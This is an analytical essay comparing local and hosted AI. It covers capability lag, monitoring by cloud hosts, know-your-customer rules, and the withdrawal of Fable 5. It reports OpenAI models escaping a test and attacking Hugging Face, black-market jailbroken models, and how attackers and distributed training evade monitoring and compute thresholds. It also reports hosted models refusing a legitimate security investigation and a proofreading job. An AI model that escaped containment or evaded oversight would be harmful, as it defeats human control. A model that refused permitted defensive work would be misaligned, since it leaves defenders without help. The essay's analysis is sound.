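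At 19.8 tokens a second, the Corsair desktop could write the output for about 15 of these tasks a day. A host would charge about $54 for that, so the desktop would pay for itself in two and a half months. This estimate is generous because it ignores electricity and the time the machine spends reading, and assumes the machine is never idle. But it is close to Ellis's experience with the business's workstation card, which paid for itself in the first two or three months, although Ellis still could not trust the model to work unsupervised.

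Most people pay for a subscription rather than by the token. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) compares subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month with laptops for local AI that cost up to $6,000. A $6,000 laptop costs as much as two and a half years of the $200 plan or 25 years of the $20 plan, and the subscriber gets a stronger model. Ackerman still sees a case for buying, because hosts may raise prices or lower usage limits, and because the data stays on the laptop. For light users, these are the main reasons to buy.

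### How far behind a single card is

Epoch AI's 2025 study is the best-known attempt to measure how good a model can be and still fit on one gaming card. Epoch AI set a limit of 28 billion weights for the period when the best card had 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 arrived. It collected scores for the strongest open-weight models under those limits and for the best models of any kind. For each of four measures, it fitted a line to each group's top scores over time and calculated the average gap between the lines.

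| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including both of the above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI concluded that a model running on one graphics card could match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be "somewhat longer". Consistent with this, the lag is longest on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions. But small models were also improving faster there, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

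The estimate is probably optimistic for two other reasons. Epoch AI took its scores from published evaluations and did not run the 4-bit versions on a gaming card, so it could easily have missed some of the quality lost in quantisation. It also budgeted memory for only 8,000 tokens of text, while many of the best small models were reasoning models that write much more.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer comparison for consumer cards. Epoch AI's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need a server. In May 2026, it estimated their average lag at four months, using an index that combines many tests. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

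Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that some smaller models, such as Qwen3.5 27B, could answer without extended reasoning and still match the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier.

Qwen3.8 27B then seemed to close most of the gap. Willison (2026) noted with some astonishment in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it reached that score in August. GLM 5.2, which has more than 25 times as many weights, scored only one point higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index that month with 63. Osman had predicted earlier in 2026 that a 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 in about 18 months, and on this index that had nearly happened by August.

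Artificial Analysis later changed the test. By late November its index had nine parts, at least five of which required the model to work as an agent, for example by carrying out office tasks or fixing software. Qwen3.8 27B scored 20. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). The gap had grown from 11 points to 45 in about three months, with no change to the small model.

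Part of that increase comes from comparing Qwen with a newer leader, but most of it probably comes from the change to a harder test. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The harder version measures more of what the best models can do, and much of that is long agent work that a 27-billion-weight model does badly.

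### Months behind or years behind

In July 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the AI people can run on personal hardware is years behind frontier AI. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months. The two estimates can both be right if they are based on different tasks, machines or ways of measuring the gap.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the chance of completing a task by raising the success rate on one step to the power of the number of steps. If a hosted model gets 99% of steps right and a local one 95%, they look almost equal on single questions. On a task that needs 50 correct steps in a row, the hosted model succeeds 61% of the time and the local one 8%. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it explains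 how a model can do well in an exam and still be a poor agent. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the largest developers also keep their lead for longer when tasks require more steps.

People who have used small models for real work give mixed reports. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, called that model the first local one that "makes sense as a general intelligence" and recommended it for programming on a laptop, although it made the laptop uncomfortably hot. Ellis, who had a more powerful graphics card, found similar models valuable for some jobs but disagreed that they were close to Anthropic's Opus models. These are only two programmers' experiences, but they suggest that a local model is useful well before it can replace a hosted one.

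The choice of machine matters as much as the choice of task. In August, two large open-weight models running on servers were close behind Claude Opus 5, even on an index that included agent tasks. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports scores of 60 for Kimi K3 and 58 for Qwen3.8-Max, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic so much money. So "months" is a fair description of the lag for an organisation that owns a server, and the word "personal" in Brundage's claim matters a great deal.

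A model's lag in months also doesn't measure how far behind it is in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the analyst yaroslavvb, calculates the lag from the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. In June 2026 this gave GLM 5.2 a lag of only 3.4 months, because it matched GPT-5.4, but the best closed model already scored nine points higher. When the frontier moves quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be unable to do much of what the newest model can. The lag also doesn't show how long users must wait for a local model to match today's best, since progress may speed up or slow down.

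Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which abilities the open models have. For models that run on one card, the evidence favours Epoch AI on short questions, while Brundage's claim is plausible for long agent tasks. The November scores point towards Brundage's claim but cannot confirm it, because they do not show when hosted models first matched Qwen3.8 27B on the new test.

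### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

Most people do not need the best model for most of what they ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this demand local models could handle. They collected about a million queries. Half were real messages to ChatGPT and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, along with two smaller sets of exam questions. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, and measured power and speed on chips including an Apple M4 Max and several data-centre chips. Their measure, "intelligence per watt", is the share of correct answers divided by the power the chip draws.

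The best single local model in 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% of the queries successfully, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 and 48.7% for the best of 2024. Intelligence per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 over the two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Because gpt-oss-120B stores 120 billion weights, it does not fit on a gaming card and needs something like a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which does fit on a gaming card, answered about 60% of the queries successfully.

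The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a query as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right. To match that rate, a user would need to know in advance which model to ask. Luck can also raise the figure. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten choices, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many models explains why the local group beat three frontier models on reasoning tests.

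The reasoning results are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, at least one local model solves 88.3% of the general reasoning problems, but a table in the appendix gives 63%. For chat, an AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. A high chat score therefore shows that local models rival a good open model of 2025, not that they rival frontier models.

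For these reasons, 71.3% is a better guide than 88.7%, but results varied widely by kind of query. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat messages but only 64.9% of general reasoning problems. All the main results concern single questions with single answers. A smaller test in the appendix covers agent tasks, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues say it shows the same broad pattern.

The study also simulated a day of 80 million queries on a mixed system. A program called a router directed easy queries to four small models on Apple chips and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Compared with sending every query to the large model, a perfect router cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%. A router that was right 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%.

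These savings are a good argument for small models, but a weaker one for local hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of the gain to using smaller models. A cloud company could run the same models in its own data centre and would probably save even more, because its chips are more efficient and many users can share each reading of the weights. The local machine's advantage is that its owner has often already paid for it.

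### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues' prediction that cheap models will approach the best ones rests on a formula for diminishing returns. Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts the next token with a number called loss, where lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as a developer spends more computing power, C, on training:

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

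The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computing power is used, because human text is never completely predictable. The exponent is small, so ten times as much computing power removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

The model compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). With these values, the leader's advantage in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The advantage shrinks because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss, and the leader has almost reached it.

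People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user with a fixed budget per token and assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold every year. Under that assumption, the user can afford larger and larger models, and eventually the largest in existence.

The timing depends on uncertain numbers. With an older estimate of the exponent, the leader's advantage peaks after about ten years instead of three. The paper's data from real models are also mixed. Cheap hosted models were catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared open models by number of weights, the gap looked constant or even growing. The number of weights reflects the limits of a local machine better than price does, so this result weakens any prediction from the paper about what a gaming card will run.

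The prediction also depends on every model learning the same thing, to predict a fixed body of human text. That gives all models the same floor to approach, so Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to synthetic data or learning by trial and error. A leader that uses these methods could keep finding new things to learn. Contests are another exception, because a slightly better hacker or trader may win most of the time. The paper is therefore stronger evidence for cheap, knowledgeable chatbots than for cheap frontier agents, which learn largely by trial and error.

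### One copy or ten thousand

Even if a local model were as good as a hosted one, its owner could run only a few copies. Osman says that eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, can run about 15 agents at once using a model with 27 billion weights. That is impressive for old hardware in a private home, but the largest AI projects of 2026 operated on a much larger scale.

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The eight old cards, running 15 agents at a time, would take almost seven years to complete the same number of agent-hours. Finishing in 88 hours would take more than 5,000 of these cards, and the agents would still be much weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21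 hours and found a new enzyme system, CNN reported in October. The eight cards would take about 55 days to do that amount of work.

These comparisons are crude. Neither company showed that it needed so many agents, and some may have repeated each other's work. Many tasks cannot be split up. Still, data centres have a lasting advantage on problems where thousands of attempts help, even as small models improve, because a company can run the improved models thousands of times too. Even large companies may struggle to get enough capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

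This changes what central hosting can achieve. Hosts probably cannot keep a given level of ability to themselves for long, since open-weight models reach servers within months and gaming cards some time later. They can keep control over large-scale use for longer, because anyone who wants 10,000 agents needs a great many chips in one place or has to rent them. (Spreading the work over many sites is possible, but harder to organise.)

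Limiting how many copies of an AI can run gives little protection against harm that needs only a few. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a suitable server could do this without a hosting company knowing. For supervision, whether a local model can do serious damage matters more than whether it matches the most advanced models.

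### A measurement that would settle the dispute

None of these studies directly measures how far models running on a personal machine lag behind the frontier on long tasks. A better test would fix the hardware first, such as a 32 GB gaming card, a desktop with 128 GB of memory and a server with eight professional cards. Testers would then run the best open-weight model that fits on each, quantised as much as the hardware requires, with enough memory left for long inputs.

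The tasks should range from single questions to projects that take a skilled person several days. Developers should not see them beforehand, so that they cannot tune their models to the test. Testers would also need to run older hosted models on the same tasks. They could then report, for each machine and task length, when a hosted model first did as well. If the lag stayed under a year even for the longest tasks, Brundage's claim would be wrong. If it grew from months to years as the tasks got longer, both estimates would be right, one for short tasks and the other for long ones.

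The test should also vary the number of copies and record the time and money that each attempt takes. If success levels off at 15 copies, a determined group with a few old gaming cards loses little by not using a data centre. If success keeps rising as the number of copies reaches the thousands, companies with large data centres will stay ahead even after everyone has the same model.

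## What a cloud host can see, and whom it can refuse

How closely a cloud host can supervise its customers depends on what it sells. A developer that serves its own model can read every question and answer, while a company that rents out servers normally cannot see what customers are running on them.

### When the developer runs the model

A customer first opens an account, which gives the developer an email address and, for paid use, payment details. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible cyberattack", can check each request before the model reads it. The model may then refuse a harmful request if the developer has trained it to. Another classifier can check the answer on its way to the customer. The developer can store the request, the answer, the time and the customer's network address.

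Classifiers work within seconds, but they assess each request with little information about who sent it or why. Stored records let an investigator take more time and use more context, for example by connecting requests that each looked innocent or noticing that twenty accounts share one payment card. This matters because a user can split a project among many false accounts, a tactic that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists among the threats to hosted models.

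A developer can close an account or restrict access in milder ways. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the cyberattack and would only pass the job to a less capable model.

Ansari rated twenty ways of supervising models in use, from monitoring requests to enforcing limits. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. Ansari judged the tools ready for use where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill, but judged none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the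 twenty and agreed exactly on five.

### When the host rents out chips

A company that rents out chips also starts with a name and a means of payment. It then records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, because it bills by the chip-hour. From these records it can estimate the size of a training run without opening a single file:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × useful operations per chip per second

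Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26.

Heim and colleagues point out that these records and the customer's network traffic do not show what kind of data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The company could notice that somebody was training a very large model without knowing whether it was meant to translate novels or design viruses.

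Customers can further limit what a cloud host sees. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt stored data and let customers keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", in which the processor works on data inside a protected area that the cloud company's staff cannot read. Amazon's engineers, for example, can maintain such a machine only through a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

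Heim and colleagues hope the same technology can also help regulators. A customer might use it to prove one fact, such as having run a required test, while keeping everything else secret. This needs more research before providers can offer it.

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer, but it cannot block one dangerous answer and allow the next.

### What monitoring catches, and where attackers go

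Developers that monitor their own models find misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises what Anthropic learned from such cases, including evidence consistent with AI allowing low-skilled attackers to work at the technical level of far more capable ones. Anthropic could hardly have found this evidence without seeing how people used its models.

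These cases do not show what share of misuse a developer catches. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. The attackers in these cases are therefore probably the more careless ones.

Timing also matters, because a ban imposed after a theft protects only later victims. Even full access to the machines does not guarantee a quick response. After its own models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that it needed to strengthen its monitoring of internal tests, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face had responded before OpenAI made contact. The attack began in a laboratory test with some safeguards deliberately turned off, so it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI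 catches misuse by customers.

The best evidence on where attackers go comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining software that security professionals built for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

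Someone who runs an open model on a private server has no host that could monitor them. A customer of an illegal reseller still uses a hosted model, but the developer sees the reseller's account, or a stolen one, instead of the real user. An identity check would miss that user, but a classifier run on the requests might still detect an attack. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a wider black market that sells jailbroken models (ones whose restrictions someone has bypassed), custom models and complete hacking services.

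This evidence fits the idea that monitoring merely moves attackers elsewhere, but does not prove it. The NCSC reported what attackers use, not what they would have used if nobody monitored hosted models. Some may have picked open models because they are cheap. The timing is also hard to interpret. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes companies were issuing. The increase that followed could reflect better open models, better attack software, or both.

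Monitoring can reduce harm even if every attacker goes elsewhere, as long as the alternatives are worse. In early 2026 they were somewhat worse. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released that January. The model was competitive with the leading American models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. By October, the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so an attacker who loses a hosted account now loses less capability than in January.

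Researchers would have to track attackers after a ban to find out whether monitoring prevents harm or only moves it. Developers could share what they know about banned groups with an agency such as the NCSC, which could record how many resumed their attacks, how soon, and how often they succeeded. The agency would have to count attacks made with every kind of model, since misuse of Claude would also fall if the same groups had moved to GLM.

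Comparing different kinds of attack would also help show whether monitoring works. If it does, stricter rules at the hosts should reduce harm most where hosted models are still far ahead of open ones, and hardly at all where open models are just as good. Black-market prices would be further evidence. If criminals pay more for resold access than honest customers pay for the same model, monitoring is costing them money, but if they pay less because the accounts are stolen, it probably isn't costing them much.

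The hardest part would be identifying the model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July attack but could not tell whether a hosted or an open model was behind it until OpenAI came forward.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The US government would set a threshold, measured in total operations, high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Providers would have to gather information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched an official "high-risk" profile. The government could tell providers to refuse particular customers. It would have to review the threshold regularly, because better methods let developers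 train equally good models with fewer operations.

The proposal rests on a difference between selling a chip and renting it out. An exporter cannot take a chip back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine small purchases into a large cluster. A rented chip provides computing power only while the rental lasts, and the provider can end the rental at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers. They feared that American cloud companies would lose business and that China would concentrate on its own chips, which the United States could not monitor.

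In January 2024 the Biden administration drafted a rule that would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included each customer's name, address, source of payment, email, telephone number and network address. A year later the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the draft.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, argues that the gap remained open because cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers. Its main example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government. The university used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, although US export controls barred Chinese buyers from purchasing them. The public learned of this only because Reuters journalists searched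 Chinese procurement documents.

The Shenzhen case is good evidence that the government could not see who was renting advanced chips, but weaker evidence that an identity check would have stopped the university. When Egan and Heim wrote, US law restricted the sale of these chips but not their use through the cloud. Without a rule about which cloud customers to refuse, Amazon could have known exactly who its customer was and still have had no legal reason to turn it away.

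The United States adopted such a rule on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies to chips bound for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

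According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies whether the chips are in one building or spread across data centres that work as a single system.

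A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, and sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that have already done this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat.

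Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

The limit still allows large training runs. At the rate assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A university that rents a few dozen chips is far below the limit, so the rule would not necessarily cover another case like the one in Shenzhen. The rule targets companies that want to train frontier models on rented American chips, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

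### How much a host may read

A know-your-customer check reveals who is using the chips. Governments may also want to know what the chips are being used for, but privacy law and encryption make this harder to find out.

Lu thinks the US Constitution permits some kinds of monitoring and probably forbids others. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but it generally gives people less protection for information they hand to a business. Lu accepts that this weaker protection may apply to records of chip use, which a cloud company needs to run its service. It does not follow that the government may demand data that a customer has encrypted so that even the cloud company cannot read it. A company that searched its customers' files only because the government told it to might count as an agent of the government, and its searches would then face the same constitutional limits.

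Lu also argues that an order to write decryption tools could amount to compelled speech under the First Amendment, because American law treats some computer code as expression. An order to report chip-hours would probably be lawful. The 2024 draft rule raised difficulties because it required reports on a model's capabilities without explaining who would determine them or how. A cloud company might have had to examine its customer's data to produce such a report.

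The compelled-speech argument seems the weaker of the two, since it relies on treating the building of a surveillance tool as a kind of statement. But even if Lu is right on both points, most existing monitoring could continue, because the arguments limit only what the US government may force companies to do. A developer could still scan requests to its own model for its own reasons, and Lu accepts the usage records on which most of the scheme proposed by Heim and colleagues depends.

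*Closing the Remote Access Loop* answers the charge of surveillance by comparing cloud companies to banks, which verify customers and report suspicious activity without, in the paper's view, spying on their finances. The comparison works for identity checks but less well for suspicious activity, because a bank can see the payments it reports. If a customer's data is encrypted, a cloud company can see only that the chips are busy, and would have to break the encryption to learn much more.

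Some customers of hosted models also arrange for the host to keep no record of their requests, and Amazon's 30-day storage rule has an exemption for some businesses. Such an arrangement would appeal to a law firm with confidential files, but also to a patient criminal. Classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but without records, investigators cannot search a month of requests for a pattern, which is how they catch people who divide a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces.

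### Work that escapes the thresholds

A customer can also avoid attention by splitting a large training run among many small sites. The chips in an ordinary run constantly exchange results over very fast cables, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before all the sites average their changes. This reduces traffic so much that a normal internet connection may be enough.

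Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that uses these methods to avoid regulation. No site could have more computing power than 16 H100s. The sites communicated at 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and the developer had two years to finish. Rahman then estimated how much of the work would be wasted:

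effective operations = operations performed × η × χ

Here η (eta) is the share that remains after losses from distributing the work, for instance because the copies diverge between averages. The other factor, χ (chi), is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size. A small site cannot hold a large model in memory, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

The table gives results for three thresholds, one each from a proposed international ban, the EU's AI Act and a California law. Rahman counts the operations towards each threshold after the losses in η. The last column gives the number of operations a single efficient cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

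| Threshold | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Share of work not wasted (η × χ) | Equivalent in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 78% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 23% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 8% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Evasion is therefore cheap at the lowest threshold and very expensive at the highest. A developer that spent $3.8 billion to pass 10^26 operations in secret would have to hide more than 4,000 sites, and a single cluster could match the resulting model with about a fifth as many operations. These results come from a simulation, though Rahman based it on published experiments and checked it against Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained over the internet. The chips that trained it spent 94.5% of their time computing and very little waiting for data.

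Rahman's developer buys its own chips, but a customer could try the same thing by renting chips from many cloud companies. Each company would see a modest, ordinary-looking customer. The November rule may leave more room for this than Rahman's scenario does, because its limit is about 760 H100s and Rahman finds that larger sites waste less. The rule counts linked data centres together, but it is less clear whether data centres with different owners are "linked" when their only connection is one customer's software.

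Cloud companies could close some of this gap by comparing their customer lists, and Egan and Heim expected that the companies would have to cooperate. Rahman recommends that governments register clusters by their total memory as well as their speed, track where chips go, examine company accounts and encourage whistleblowers. Most of these measures would help governments find the people and money involved, which are harder to divide among 4,000 sites.

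Another weakness of all the thresholds in the table is that they count only training. Ansari compared the main rules based on computing power and found that none placed any duty on inference. Yet a model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, with no extra training. Egan and Heim also left inference out of their proposal, although they thought governments might want to supervise it later.

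Checking identities is harder for inference than for training, because a few large customers run training jobs that last for months, while millions of people and programs send short requests to finished models. Reading these requests also intrudes on privacy much more than counting chips does. A government could start with the largest users, who are easy to find in billing records. This would not cover open-weight models on private servers, which Ansari treats as a gap in every tool that depends on a host.

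### When a refusal stops the defender

Stricter monitoring leads to more refusals, and some of them affect legitimate users. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 while it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's models. Its security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried to analyze a log full of real attack commands using frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. Using AI, the team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

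Hugging Face therefore turned to a local Chinese model because the hosted ones refused to help, not because it distrusted the cloud or wanted to save money. Using a local model also protected privacy, because it did not send the stolen login details that the log referred to outside the company's own systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but Hugging Face's own account names no provider.

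Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators had to follow one. At the time it suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its own models to test them. The episode is strong evidence that refusals can obstruct a defender, but we can learn little from it about how criminals escape monitoring.

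Willison writes that open-weight Chinese models seem to have none of these restrictions, and that users could probably remove any that did exist. American developers were making their models more cautious under the threat of export controls, a month after the US government had banned Claude Fable. Willison suspects that rules meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. He could be right, but one blocked investigation is not enough to show it, because nobody knows how many attacks the same safeguards prevented. Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose a capable local model and test it before they need it.

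Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, which sells security for AI systems and so has some interest in the subject, thinks the fault is narrower. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, she argues that developers can keep their safeguards but need to give genuine investigators a verified way past them. At the time, no frontier provider had one. OpenAI later offered Hugging Face "trusted access", which is a step in this direction.

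Developers would then use identity checks to grant access as well as to refuse it. A developer that had verified a hospital's security team could answer questions from the team that it would refuse from a stranger. However, the team would have to apply before an attack, and small organisations with no security staff are the least likely to do so. A verified account would also be worth more to a thief or reseller than an ordinary one, so developers would have to watch their most trusted customers especially closely.

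## Switching off hosted and local AI

Switching off an AI can mean refusing a user, withdrawing a model from all users, halting a running job, or destroying every copy of the weights so that nobody can run the model again. A company that hosts a model can do the first three within hours, and sometimes within seconds. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of these to other people's copies, and nobody can be sure of destroying every copy.

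| Act | Model that only its developer hosts | Published weights on other people's machines | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a user | The host closes or limits the account | Each owner decides who may use the machine | The host or owner, or a government with authority over them |
| Withdraw a model | The host stops offering it but keeps the weights | Download sites can remove the file, but existing copies still work | The developer or download site, or a government with authority over them |
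| Halt a running job | The host stops the job on its own machines | The owner stops the program or cuts the power | Whoever operates the machine, or a government that can reach the operator |
| Destroy every copy | The developer deletes its copies and backups | Every owner has to delete, and nobody has a full list of owners | The developer while it holds every copy; nobody after publication |

If a cloud company sells access to a developer's model running on its own machines, the developer needs that company's help to withdraw it. Google can halt Gemini on a customer's premises by ending the exchange of proofs that the server depends on, but Anthropic cannot halt the copies of its models on the Pentagon's national security systems.

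An official can order a refusal, a withdrawal or a halt on weak evidence and lift the order later. Deletion is much harder to reverse. It destroys a model that was expensive to train, and perhaps evidence that investigators need. It is also hard to prove, because a developer can show that it wiped its disks but not that nobody copied the model file beforehand.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

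On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a smaller group.

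The directive did not bar American citizens, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that the company would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality. Anthropic had no means of doing that on a Friday evening, and an email address and a payment card do not show a user's nationality.

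Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, notes that many requests come from customers' own software, such as sales platforms and coding tools. An American company could hold the account while its engineers in Bangalore used the model. Anthropic therefore withdrew the model from all users, although the order applied only to some.

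The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the best public record of how long this took. He still had access at 9:01 pm Eastern, and then set a script to send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded just before 9:58 pm. The 37th failed at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and returned an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

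Willison's log covers only one customer, so others may have lost access earlier or later. It also doesn't separate the technical work of switching off access, which may have taken only minutes, from everything else Anthropic had to do that evening, such as reading the letter, taking advice and deciding how to comply.

Reports differ on who gave the order and how much notice Anthropic had. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* attributes the directive to the White House, while Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* attributes it to the Commerce Department. The Commerce attribution is better supported because, according to Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed it.

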